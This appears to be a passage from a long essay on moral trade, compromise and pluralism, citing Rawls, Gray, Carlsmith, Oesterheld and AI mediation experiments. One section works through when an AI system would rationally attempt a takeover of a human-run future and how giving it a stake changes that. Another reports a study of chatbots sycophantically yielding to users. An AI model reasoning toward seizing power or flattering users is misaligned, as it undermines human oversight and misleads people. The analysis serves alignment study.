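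Their first theorem is about one person. Suppose Joan values "taking the distant post" at 5, because it could turn out to mean either of two arrangements, one worth 8 to her and the other 2. If she works out which is which before deciding, she can choose the one worth 8. If both turn out to be worth 5, she has lost nothing. On average, then, refinement makes her better off. The theorem needs two assumptions:

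- Her present valuation of the option equals the average of the valuations she might have after refinement. This rules out someone who already expects that thinking harder will make the option look worse.
- She thinks it possible that the versions differ in value.

It also assumes that thinking takes no time or effort. If each refinement takes time and effort and helps less than the one before, she should stop when the expected gain is no longer worth it.

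A second theorem concerns dilemmas. Joan's work is a reason to go and her father is a reason to stay, but one version of the distant post might let her work for three weeks at a time and spend the next three at home. If that version turned out to be best for both her work and her father, she could choose it without deciding how much each should count. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has some chance of revealing such an option if the person's beliefs allow for one. This assumption is mild, but it is already close to the conclusion. The theorem doesn't establish how likely Joan is to find such an option, and for many dilemmas the chance may be tiny.

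The third theorem is about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. London and Mohseni consider two players with two moves each, and let one player split a move into two versions. If both players prefer the same version, they will use it, and the game is no longer purely a contest. If they prefer different versions, they are on average no worse off than before. The players' expected total payoff in the best equilibrium of the new game is therefore above zero. This requires that the players share the same beliefs about the game and that their payoffs can stop being perfectly opposed. It doesn't apply to chess or poker, where the rules keep the payoffs opposed. The proof also uses a stronger assumption, that versions which are better for one player don't tend to be worse for the other. That assumption may not hold in a bitter conflict. Because the result is about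 the players' total, it doesn't guarantee that each of them gains.

The last theorem uses Nash's rule again. Two people who are alike in every relevant respect divide a single good, and each gets half. They then discover that the good has two parts, which they can divide separately. If there is some chance that they care about the parts in different proportions, both can expect to do better. In the best case, each cares about only one part and both get everything they want. The more their priorities differ, the more they gain, while two people with identical tastes would have nothing to exchange.

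The proof relies on the claim that adding options never lowers anyone's share under Nash's rule, which isn't true in general. Suppose the best available deal gives each side a gain of 75, and someone thinks of another that gives the first side 100 and the second side 70. The product of the gains rises from 5,625 to 7,000, so the rule selects the new deal, and the second side ends up worse off. The theorem is therefore safest as a claim about what similar bargainers can expect on average. When bargainers are unequal, the one who is doing well has a reason to discourage looking for more deals.

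These results support asking what each side wants before deciding how to divide what is in dispute. But asking can also reveal that both sides want the same part, which makes a bargain harder to reach.

### Views that always want more

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers how far trade could go if people had vastly more resources than they do now. Suppose most people want the kind of common-sense utopia described earlier, and a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, because more galaxies would add little to the first group's utopia.

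The same resources can also serve two views at once. A hedonist might want people to feel bliss, and an objective list theorist might want them to be wise. A society of people who are both blissful and wise could satisfy each view almost completely, whereas splitting the resources would give each view only half of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "hybrid good". Hybrid goods are easiest to find when neither side is too particular. If the hedonist insists on whatever produces the most pleasure per unit of energy, there may be no energy left for wisdom.

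Trade therefore achieves least between people who always want more of what they value and have very exact ideas about what that is. If two such groups each control half of all resources, and no single good would serve both sets of values, bargaining gives them almost nothing beyond the half they already had. People with similar values can be the worst trading partners. For example, two people who both care above all about worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

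A good outcome may then depend on how much the right view controls before any trade begins. Today, few people except altruists have ambitions on the scale of galaxies. But once people have satisfied their ordinary wants, many may turn to unlimited ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists' share of the people with unlimited wants will be only about ten times their share of the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would make up about one in a hundred of the people with unlimited wants.

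The result also depends on when people bargain. People who are now fairly poor by the standards of such a future might settle for a comfortable life and let others have the distant galaxies, but they may want galaxies too once they are rich enough to take comfort for granted.

### Threats and unequal power

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. An ordinary trade, by contrast, leaves both sides better off than if they had never met.

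The deep ecologists and animal welfarists illustrate this under Nash's rule. They are evenly matched, so each expects 50 from a fight. If the ecologists commit to making wild animals suffer far more unless there is an agreement, the welfarists' expected value without a deal drops from 50 to 20, while the ecologists' stays at 50. Nash's rule then gives the welfarists about 48 and the ecologists about 77. The welfarists end up with less than they expected from a fight before the threat, even though the ecologists never carry it out.

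Threats that people do carry out could be worse still. If they use up only 1% of all resources, and goods and bads count equally, the future loses about 2% of its possible value. But if a given amount of resources can do a hundred times as much harm as good, the harm outweighs everything achieved with the other 99%. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that preventing threats is worth large sacrifices. They say they have not studied the problem closely, and that researchers publish little about it, partly because discussing threats may make them more likely. They are also unsure whether all sides would accept laws against threats. It can be hard to tell whether someone who withholds help until they are paid is making a threat or just bargaining, and people who benefit from the confusion have no reason to clear it up. People with the best values may also be the least willing to make threats, so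 they may lose most of what they have to those who are willing.

Even without threats, trade can fail to protect a good minority view. If very few people hold power, that view may have no representative among them. If power is widely shared and the majority decides, it can ban things that a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about them. To benefit from trade, a minority needs the right to make a deal as well as something to offer.

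How much trade can achieve depends on which moral view is correct. If nobody carries out threats, MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade would probably produce a mostly-great future on every kind of view they consider, except those on which value keeps growing in proportion to resources. If even a small but significant share of resources goes into carrying out threats, a mostly-great future is likely only if value has an upper limit, bads don't weigh much more than goods, and bads are subtracted from goods before the limit is applied.

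These arguments, and those about convergence, have changed MacAskill's estimate. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, and after more analysis settled on 5–10%. The figure is an average over all the ways things could go, not the chance of a great future. It is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and it assumes that very good futures are a narrow target. On easygoing views, a few successful compromises might be enough to reach one.

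### Is it harder to compromise on principle?

Many philosophers think bargaining suits conflicts of interest, such as a dispute over the price of a flat, better than conflicts of principle, such as the one over euthanasia. Räikkä questions this in *When Is It Hard to Compromise?* (2025). He describes a compromise as a voluntary agreement in which both sides concede something and continue to disagree. If a buyer and a seller talk until they agree on what the flat is worth, they have not compromised, because they no longer disagree.

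Räikkä accepts that the two kinds of conflict differ. Suppose two friends are free only on Sunday mornings, when one goes to church and the other visits her sick mother. Neither has to think the other should live as she does, so each can give up a Sunday now and then without either having been wrong. But if two doctors recommend different drugs for the same patient, each has to think the other ought to agree. A doctor who was happy for her colleague to believe the opposite would not seem to believe her own advice. The same is true of people who disagree about whether euthanasia should be legal.

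Räikkä replies to three arguments that conflicts of principle are harder to settle than conflicts of interest. The philosopher Theodore Benditt argued that people can see an opponent's interests as a legitimate claim on them, but not an opponent's false principles. Räikkä answers that people usually compromise because they expect to gain by it, rather than because they find the other side's claim legitimate, and that a concession of principle can also achieve something important. The second argument is that giving way on principle causes more regret, but someone who sells a much-loved house for less than she hoped may also regret it bitterly. The third is that people who compromise their principles lose their integrity and other people's respect. Räikkä points out that a hard-headed negotiator can lose face by giving way on price, and that people can make moral concessions for moral reasons.

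These replies show that principles are not inherently harder to compromise on. They may still be harder in practice, a question Räikkä leaves to empirical research, and some evidence suggests that they are. Tomasik cites studies of "sacred values", which people refuse to trade for money. Offering them money makes them less willing to compromise, but they may give way if the other side also concedes something sacred. If Joan's brother thinks it would be wrong to put their father in a home, he may be insulted if she offers him money to agree. He might still listen if she offered to delay her move abroad by a year. This suggests that conflicts of principle can be open to trade, but that both sides have to make the same kind of concession, as Victoria and Paul did.

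Splitting the difference can also be a mistake when the dispute is about what is true. Räikkä imagines two doctors who disagree about how to treat a man with heart disease. Each treatment is fairly safe, but any compromise between them would be much riskier. A long argument would also be worse for the patient than either treatment. One doctor should give way now, perhaps in return for having the final say next time.

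## Can people live together without agreeing on values?

Most people obey the same laws and use the same courts as neighbours whose values they reject, and mostly leave those neighbours alone rather than negotiate with them. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) argues that a society can be stable if people with different values accept the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. The British philosopher John Gray thinks Rawls requires too much agreement. He argues in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) that people need only accept common institutions as terms of peace.

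### The same rules for different reasons

Rawls thinks that free people will always hold different religious and philosophical views, and that a government could impose one view on everyone only through oppression. He therefore looks for agreement on something narrower, a "political conception of justice". This is a set of principles for citizens' basic rights and society's main institutions that doesn't depend on any one religion or philosophy. An overlapping consensus exists when people with opposing views all accept such principles on moral grounds.

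In his main example, a religious believer supports freedom of conscience because her faith teaches toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill supports it because he values autonomy or individuality. A third person has no complete theory of life, but thinks that fair cooperation normally matters more than whatever conflicts with it.

Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, an arrangement that each side keeps only out of self-interest, like a treaty between hostile states. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers had a duty to suppress heresy. If they tolerated each other, they did so only because neither side could win. Rawls's test for a real consensus is whether each group would still support the rules if it became dominant.

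A modus vivendi can turn into a consensus. After the Reformation, people accepted toleration reluctantly, as the only alternative to endless war. Rawls suggests that people who live under such rules may come to value them without first checking whether their religion permits it, because most people's beliefs don't form a tight system. If they later notice a conflict, they may revise their religious views instead of giving up toleration.

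Rawls admits that his approach can't be completely neutral. Someone might insist that a whole people's salvation depends on imposing the true faith, even if doing so causes civil war. Rawls would have to deny this, and so rely on a view about religion that his opponent rejects. He also doubts that every utilitarian could join the consensus, since restricting some people's liberties might increase total welfare.

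### Terms of peace

Gray objects that people who disagree about the good life will also disagree about justice, and that justice itself can make conflicting demands. Suppose a government once took land from a community, and other families have farmed it for generations. Both the community and the families have a just claim to the land. Like Berlin, Gray believes that there are several final values and that they conflict. He concludes that different societies can settle such conflicts in different ways without any society being mistaken.

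He therefore gives up the search for an ideal constitution. "We need common institutions in which many forms of life can coexist," he writes, and denies that this requires common values. Cockram (2021), in *A counter-enlightenment of the present*, explains that on this view people may accept the institutions out of moral conviction or simply because they prefer peace to conflict.

Gray also complains that Rawls moves every fundamental question from parliaments to judges. This is partly unfair, because Rawls leaves some of the hardest questions to politics, including exactly where to separate church and state.

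Rawls's worry about stability is harder for Gray to answer. *Cooperative Capacities of the Rational* (Basu, 2021) re-examines Rawls's assumption that self-interest can't motivate people to restrain themselves or cooperate. There is good reason to doubt this assumption, because a party that is strong today may be weak in ten years and so has a selfish reason to keep rules that protect the weak. But that incentive gives little protection to a small minority that will never be strong.

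### The Amish schools

The Amish of New York are such a minority. From 1966 to 2019, the state let unvaccinated children attend school if they had sincere religious objections. Legislators ended this exemption after the largest measles outbreak in nearly 20 years, but kept the medical one (Curtis, 2026, *New York Is Fining Amish Schools Over Vaccines*). In 2022 the state fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated children. Amish plaintiffs sued, arguing that the law violates their right to practise their religion freely.

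Both sides can accept religious freedom, for different reasons, and still disagree about where it ends. Rawls expects this. An overlapping consensus rules out an official religion, but it doesn't fix the exact limits of each liberty. He would, however, restrict arguments on such basic questions to common sense and uncontroversial science. People could cite how easily measles spreads from an unvaccinated school, but not the claim that God forbids vaccination or that Amish life is backward. This excludes bad arguments on both sides, but two fair-minded citizens could still weigh parents' liberty against children's health differently.

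Under a 1990 precedent, courts allow a law to burden religious practice if it is neutral, applies generally and has a rational basis. The Amish plaintiffs say that a state can't be neutral if it ends religious exemptions but keeps medical ones. Federal courts rejected this argument, but according to SCOTUSblog's *Miller v. McDonald*, the Supreme Court told the appeals court in December 2025 to reconsider in light of *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, in which it had sided with parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons on gender and sexuality. The Court did so partly because the schools already let children miss lessons for other reasons, according to *Religious Liberty and the Supreme Court*, a summary by the US Catholic bishops' conference.

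The appeals court upheld New York's law again in June 2026, according to the California Department of Justice's *Citation of Supplemental Authority* (2026). The Amish have asked the Supreme Court to intervene again. On December 3, the Court refused a Maine parent's request for an exemption in a separate case (Totenberg and Hopz, *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds*, 2026).

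A follower of Gray would look for terms that both sides could live with. The three schools are private and only Amish children attend them, so the state might exempt them on condition that unvaccinated children stay at home during outbreaks. The old exemption can be seen as such a truce, and its end illustrates Rawls's worry, since the majority withdrew it after one outbreak. But a consensus might not have saved it either, because legislators could sincerely value religious freedom and still think children's health outweighed it. Any truce like this also puts some of the risk on people who never agreed to it, such as the children themselves and neighbours who can't have the vaccine for medical reasons.

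### A patchwork society

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, apply ideas close to Gray's to artificial intelligence. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people would end up with the same values if they had enough time and information and were free from bias and coercion. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace with a different one and still have a consistent geometry. Because disagreement has persisted despite education and debate, they propose treating it as permanent.

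They attribute the axiom to Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating humanity's wishes. This is only partly fair, since he didn't want his machine to act where those wishes conflict.

Leibo and colleagues think that courts, legislatures, norms and negotiation, rather than shared values, hold societies together. These can work even when people dislike the results. Someone who loses a lawsuit may accept the ruling because the procedure was fair. Others follow the rules out of habit or because they benefit from them. Governments also use force, as the United States did to desegregate schools after *Brown v. Board of Education*.

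This describes well how people with different values get along, but it doesn't show that they can do so without any shared values. A person who accepts an unwelcome ruling because the procedure was fair must share some idea of fairness with the court, which is already a small overlapping consensus.

Leibo and colleagues accept that better information can settle some disagreements, but they don't assume that people will converge even on facts, because standards of evidence vary between cultures. This also goes further than their argument requires. New York can't manage its dispute sensibly without knowing how measles spreads, which doesn't depend on what a community believes.

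They propose four principles for AI systems:

- Contextual grounding: a system should know enough about its situation to judge what is appropriate. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from technical support.
- Community customization: communities should shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Continual adaptation: systems should keep learning from people's approval and disapproval as norms change.
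- Polycentric governance: users, developers, platforms and regulators should each have authority over some decisions.

Customization is the hardest of these, because communities disagree internally too. A strict religious community might want a system that discourages members from leaving, but a teenager in that community who is thinking of leaving may want honest answers. The wider society could require the system to give them, but the community may see this as an attack on its way of life.

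### Are some practices simply wrong?

Critics of this approach object that some practices are atrocities rather than local customs. If a community keeps slaves, outsiders should try to end slavery, not look for terms on which slaveholders and everyone else can live in peace.

Gray can agree, because he believes in universal evils as well as universal goods, and thinks we can use them to judge any way of life. In his view, a government is illegitimate if it survives by systematically injuring interests that any worthwhile life depends on. Cockram discusses an objection from the political theorist Matt Sleat, who argues that people also disagree about which interests belong on this list. If so, Gray's view rests on disputed values, which is what he accuses Rawls of. Even peace is a disputed value, because a member of a warrior class might rather die fighting than coexist, as Hausheer points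 out in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a review of Gray's book.

Cockram suggests that Gray could drop his universal list of evils and ask only whether a government is acceptable to the people living under it. But people who have learned to expect very little may accept very little, as the Calcutta widows did. It seems better for Gray to keep the list and admit that it is controversial. A short list of evils still leaves room for many more ways of life than a full theory of justice does.

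Leibo and colleagues also deny that "anything goes". They say that peaceful coexistence often relies on widely held procedural norms and on the condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. In their view, political systems such as liberal democracies defend these norms to protect pluralism and stop coexistence from breaking down, not because the norms are timeless truths. They don't consider this relativism, since researchers can rigorously study which ways of handling conflict work, even though the content of norms varies.

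This is a good reason to forbid acts that start wars, but a weaker reason to forbid cruelty that keeps the peace. Some slave societies lasted for centuries. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues acknowledge in an earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), that shared norms can also stabilize bad behaviour. They could reply that slavery isn't coexistence, because enslaved people have no say in the courts and legislatures that are supposed to settle conflicts. But this assumes that everyone is entitled to a say, which is a moral claim that slaveholders rejected. Desegregation raises the same problem. The framework explains how the federal government could impose it on people who objected, but not why the government was right to do so.

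### Experiments on finding common ground

People who expect to keep disagreeing may still agree about more than they realize. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. In small groups, each person wrote an opinion on a political question, such as immigration or the minimum wage. A language model drafted possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticized this statement, and the system revised it.

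For comparison, some participants acted as mediators and wrote group statements. Group members preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time, and outside judges rated them clearer and fairer. The members' positions also moved closer together, by about eight percentage points on average. This didn't happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator.

The preference for the machine was modest, and the people it was compared with were not professional mediators. People can also endorse the same statement and still disagree about what to do. For example, everyone might agree that the government should help with childcare "where it can afford to" and then argue about what it can afford.

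Leibo and colleagues (2024) cite this experiment when describing the view that all disagreement comes from misunderstanding. But a mediator can be useful even if that view is false. Group members may support a statement for different moral reasons, as in Rawls's consensus, or accept it as a compromise.

Also in 2024, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to find agreement about values rather than policies. They asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to three divisive requests, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to, and summarized the answer as a value. Participants then read about people who had moved from one value to another and judged whether the change had made those people wiser. The researchers combined these judgements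 into a "moral graph", in which arrows point from each value to those that participants considered wiser.

About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. This is impressive for such a divisive topic, but the question was how to advise someone, not whether abortion is wrong or should be legal. People on opposite sides of that dispute could both want the chatbot to help the girl think about her faith and her future.

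### Keeping disagreement visible

Later work examines what such methods leave out. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project in which community organizations helped train an AI system to generate images of inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. The researchers then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and converted them into training preferences by majority vote. People favoured the trained system's images over the original's, but often gave neutral answers.

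A neutral answer might mean that two images were equally good, that they didn't show enough, or that one was safer and the other more comfortable. A majority vote hides these differences. Mushkani accepts that AI systems have to simplify, but thinks they should keep a record of dissent and let the people affected challenge the categories.

AI systems can also hide disagreement in ordinary conversation by agreeing with each user. If Joan and her brother each asked a system whether she should go abroad, it might agree with both. Its answers together would cover both views, but each sibling would hear only their own. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that systems should instead admit the limits of any one view, point out conflicts between values, and change position only for a reason.

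They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 198 conversations and GPT-4o in 100. Newer models have since superseded both. In each conversation, a user asked for guidance while expressing an opinion, then pushed a stronger version of that opinion without giving new evidence or arguments. Three independent annotators judged the replies.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73% | 81% |
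| Changes of position made for a good reason | 18% | 11% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49% | 62% |

The remaining changes were mixed. The models resisted best when facts could settle the question, and gave in most on personal and professional matters. These figures probably overstate the problem. The users never offered a new reason, so the models had little chance to change their answers for a good one, and the annotators had to count unclear cases as giving in. A third of the users' original claims were also broadly correct.

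Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about what counts as a good reason. An annotator who accepts only published research will judge some replies differently from one who also accepts personal experience or moral intuition. The same difficulty arises in deciding which disagreements a system should show. A system asked about the Amish schools should explain why people disagree about the limits of religious freedom, but it would mislead users by presenting the effectiveness of the measles vaccine as equally debatable.

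## Can human values be reconciled with those of other minds?

People with conflicting values can argue, vote and make deals because they can say what they want and understand each other's replies. Animals can't do any of this. Aliens might be able to, but they could want things that horrify us. AI systems already talk fluently, though it is unclear how far their words reflect settled aims.

### Should animals count in their own right?

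Critics argue that Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating humanity's wishes wrongs animals by giving them no vote, just as a procedure covering only men would wrong women. Men might come to care equally about women if they knew more and thought longer, but nobody would accept that possibility as a reason to leave women out.

The critics think the risk is greater for animals. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and they already make farm animals suffer immensely for taste. A machine that followed human wishes could cause such suffering on a far larger scale. It might spread wildlife to other planets because people find nature beautiful, which would also spread the hunger and disease that wild animals endure. It might also run vast numbers of simulated creatures that can suffer. These would be especially easy to mistreat, since copying a program takes little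 effort and people might not know whether it feels anything.

The critics would instead extrapolate the wishes of every being that can feel, adding new beings only once they exist. If the machine tried to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted, it could create trillions of minds with one trivial wish, grant it, and ignore everyone else.

The main reply to the critics is that if there are good reasons to include animals, people who knew more and thought more clearly should find those reasons convincing and include them. Yudkowsky also thinks that programmers who gave animals a vote would unfairly favour the people who care about animals over those who don't.

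This reply is weaker if reflection leads people to different values depending on where they start, as Street's argument suggests. Giving animals a vote matters most if humanity would still neglect them after reflection. In that case, the programmers would be overruling humanity and would need to be very confident that they were right. But leaving animals out is also the programmers' choice, and it affects beings who had no say in it.

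It is also unclear what a squirrel would want if it knew more. A squirrel that understood ethics would be so different from the original that we might learn little from its wishes about what is good for the original. Norlin's more modest standard is what a being would want if it knew everything it could know. By that standard, the squirrel would want food, safety and freedom from pain, which we could have guessed without a superintelligent machine. A simple rule against causing severe suffering for trivial reasons would prevent much of what the critics fear, without requiring anyone to work out what a squirrel would want if it knew more.

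### Comparing welfare across species

A well-informed fox would still want to eat the squirrel. The critics expect victims' wishes to outweigh those of predators, because the wish to escape intense suffering is probably the strongest any creature can have. Checking this would require comparing the welfare of different species.

The methods for comparing two people work even less well across species. Scoring each creature's best life 1 and its worst 0 assumes that a hen has as much at stake as a human. Edgeworth's method depends on which differences in happiness a creature can notice, and a hen can't tell us which ones it notices. Harsanyi's method requires us to imagine having a hen's tastes, which is harder than imagining another person's.

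Experiments can show what a hen prefers. If she will push open a heavier door to reach a nest than to reach food, she probably wants the nest more at that moment. But this only compares her preferences with each other, not with ours. It also isn't obvious that simpler minds suffer less, because a hen that can't dread next week also can't reassure herself that the pain will soon end.

The uncertainty matters because there are so many animals. Suppose 20 billion farm animals live in misery. If each counts for a tenth as much as a person in the same state, this is as bad as two billion people living in misery. If each counts for a thousandth, it is as bad as 20 million. Even the lower figure is a good reason to change how people farm, so we don't always need a precise comparison. But a machine that added up every creature's wishes would need one. If it gave every creature an equal vote, animals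 would outvote humanity. If it weighted votes by how much each creature can suffer or feel pleasure, the result would depend on numbers that nobody knows.

### Splitting the difference with aliens

Humans might be unable to agree even with aliens who could speak for themselves. In the story *Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and suffer. Their ancestors had far more young than they could feed, and eating children became the centre of Babyeater morality. The Super Happy People have eliminated pain from their own lives and are horrified that humans let children feel any. The humans want to stop the Babyeaters, and the Super Happy People want to change both other species. The novelist Peter Watts observes in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the crew find it surprisingly hard to explain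 why eating babies is wrong.

The Super Happy People are by far the most powerful, and they propose a compromise that would change all three species. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before they became conscious. Humans would stop feeling pain and, like the Super Happy People, start eating unconscious infants of their own. The Super Happy People would also adopt some human values. Yudkowsky wrote one ending in which humanity goes along with the plan and another in which members of the crew destroy a star to cut off the route to the rest of humanity, killing billions of people.

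The proposal is very different from a moral trade, though it may look fair because every species gives something up. Victoria and Paul keep their values and use them to judge whether their deal is worthwhile, whereas the Super Happy People's plan would replace the values by which each species judges it. Everyone might be content afterwards, but that wouldn't show the plan was good, because people who had taken a pill that made them think murder was acceptable might be content too.

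Splitting the difference between values can also produce something that nobody wanted. Neither humans nor the Super Happy People, for example, see any point in eating unconscious infants. A better bargain would look for things that matter a lot to one side and require little sacrifice from the others. Humans might agree to prevent their children's worst pains in return for keeping the milder ones. The midpoint depends on who takes part. If a fourth species with stranger values had arrived, the same rule would have required humans to change even more, although nobody had given them a better reason to.

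But the humans can't insist that each species leave the others alone, because they want to force the Babyeaters to change. The Super Happy People have a similar argument for changing humans, since human children also suffer without having agreed to it. Humans can answer that being eaten alive is far worse than a grazed knee. This is a good answer, but it depends on how much suffering justifies interference, and the Super Happy People set that threshold lower.

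Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky chose aliens who harm their children, rather than aliens who spend their resources on something pointless. Societies often let outsiders cross a boundary to protect someone inside it, as when the police enter a home where parents are abusing a child. They are much less willing to let outsiders interfere because the residents seem to be wasting their money. By this standard, humans may rescue the Babyeaters' children but should leave as much of the culture intact as they can, which the humans in the story try to do. Carlsmith doesn't claim that this approach is neutral, since deciding which harms justify interference still relies on human values.

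### Would an AI accept a future run by humans?

If a future optimized for slightly different values would be worth little to us, the reverse may also be true. Suppose an AI system's values differ slightly from ours, and people use advanced technology to build exactly the future they want. That future might be almost worthless by the system's standards, which would give the system a reason to seize power even if it would probably fail.

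Suppose the system values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. If it values a future run by humans at 2, an attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 2%. If it values that future at 90, the chance must be above 90%. This assumes that the system has no objection to takeover itself. Without such an objection, even a system that values the human-run future at 99 would gain from an attempt that was 99.5% likely to succeed.

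The same reasoning applies to humans. Carlsmith gives the example of classical utilitarians, who might fill the universe with bliss if they had unlimited power, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible and might empty it. They can live together today partly because neither group has that much power.

### Many agents instead of one

If concentrated power is the problem, dividing it among many agents might help, but mainly those who get a share. Suppose one agent fills its part of the universe with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks. Someone who cares about none of these is no better off than under a single paperclip maximizer. With more agents, it is more likely that one shares this person's values, but if the match has to be exact, it remains unlikely.

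Rivals might also stop each other from going to extremes, but an agent with only a tenth of the galaxies can still optimize that tenth as hard as it likes. Agents that had to live alongside one another might create something better than any of them would have built alone, as people sometimes do in cities. Anyone making this argument needs to explain why the result would be good by the standards of someone with no influence over it. Division does reduce the temptation to seize power, because a system that needs many partners can expect only a fraction of the gains.

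Rival agents might merge by building a successor that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. In Tomasik's example, evenly matched animal welfarists and deep ecologists get about 61 and 63 units of utility, respectively, under Nash's rule. At that point, giving the welfarists one more unit would leave the ecologists with about 1.22 fewer. A single agent that gave the welfarists' utility 1.22 times as much weight as the ecologists' would therefore choose the same deal. If all the rivals merged this way, anyone whose values were missing from the sum would in effect face one powerful agent again.

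Rivals could avoid the losses of fighting by merging into a successor that acts on a weighted sum of their values, but they might not manage to do so. They would first have to agree on the weights, which is another bargaining problem. Each would also need proof that the successor would follow the agreed sum. If they disagreed about the facts as well, they would have to decide whose beliefs the successor should act on.

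### Giving AI systems a stake

People could also make seizing power less attractive to AI systems by guaranteeing them a share of the future. Some kinds of system would need only a small share. Suppose a system can get 95% of what it wants from 1% of all resources. If people credibly promise it that 1%, a takeover is worth attempting only if the chance of success is above 95%. But if the value it gets is proportional to its resources, the same promise gives it only 1% of what it wants, and it would still attempt a takeover with a 2% chance of success.

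People who can retrain or delete a system can easily break a promise to it, so to be credible they would need laws or institutions that bind them, and perhaps a record of keeping smaller promises. Sharing power is risky because a system that people have misjudged could use its share to gain more.

Carlsmith thinks there are moral reasons for tolerance as well as practical ones. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips. In a liberal society, their neighbours have no more right to stop them than to stop stamp collectors. If the group became so successful, by fair means, that most of the universe's resources would eventually go towards paperclips, Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he would see it as very different from a group killing everyone and taking their property.

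He applies the same reasoning to Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating humanity's wishes. He thinks the procedure should plausibly include any AI systems that matter morally and already share the world with us when someone carries it out. If having values different from ours justified excluding them, it would also justify excluding many humans.

These arguments depend on AI systems having settled values, and recent evidence that they do is weak. The chatbots that Vishwarupe and colleagues tested often gave in to users who offered no new reasons, and the models that Cho and colleagues studied confused moral goodness with good grammar. Both studies concern judgements about what people ask or describe, not what a system would do with power, and a system with firm aims might still flatter its users. But they are good reasons not to assume that a model's stated aims are a reliable basis for a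 bargain.

### Cooperating with minds out of reach

Bargains usually require some contact between the parties. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that we can cooperate even with distant aliens we will never meet or observe.

He starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who can't communicate each choose between giving $2 to every other player and taking $5 for themselves. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by taking. But each player gets $38 if everyone gives and only $5 if everyone takes. If the players know that they all reason alike, a player's decision to give is evidence that the others will give too, although it doesn't cause them to. Each other giver adds $2 to the player's winnings, so giving is better if it raises the expected number of other givers by more than 2.5 out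 of 19.

Hofstadter called cooperation of this kind "superrationality". Oesterheld extends it to the universe as follows:

1. The universe is probably large enough to contain many civilizations that we can never reach.
2. Some of their members reason about choices like this one much as we do, but have different values.
3. Some of them care about what happens in our part of the universe, as we may care about theirs.
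4. Each of us can sometimes do a lot for the others' values at little cost to our own.
5. If we do so, we have evidence that similar reasoners elsewhere do the same, so we should expect our own values to be better served overall.

Suppose you care only about reducing suffering, and hardly any is left where you live. You could reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to you, or create a happy society of artists and scientists, which is worth 100 to some distant beings. One of those beings cares mainly about art. Her world is full of art but also of misery, which she could relieve with little sacrifice. If she reasons as you do, your decision to create the society is evidence that she will relieve the misery.

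The beings we help don't have to be the ones who help us. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* describes three agents in a circle, each able to help only the next. Each can still reason that by helping the next agent, it makes help from the previous one more likely. Oesterheld concludes that everyone who reasons this way should maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that give each of them equal gains. This sum resembles Harsanyi's formula and, like it, depends on comparing the utilities of different minds.

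Many philosophers reject the last step of Oesterheld's argument because they accept causal decision theory, which holds that we should consider only what our choices cause. In Newcomb's problem, the best-known test case, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a small sum. A highly reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one behind. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already inside. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking only the closed one.

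Even if a choice can matter as evidence of what others will choose, it may be weak evidence about minds unlike our own. Nguyen and a co-author imagine a million agents, 10,000 of whom share your values. Each can take $1 for their own values or produce $3 to divide equally among everyone's. Your choice raises the chance that another agent chooses the same by 0.002 if they share your values and by 0.001 if they don't. Taking is then worth about $21 to your values, and sharing is worth about $30. But taking would be better if the increase for agents with different values were below about 0.0007, roughly a third of the increase for agents who share yours.

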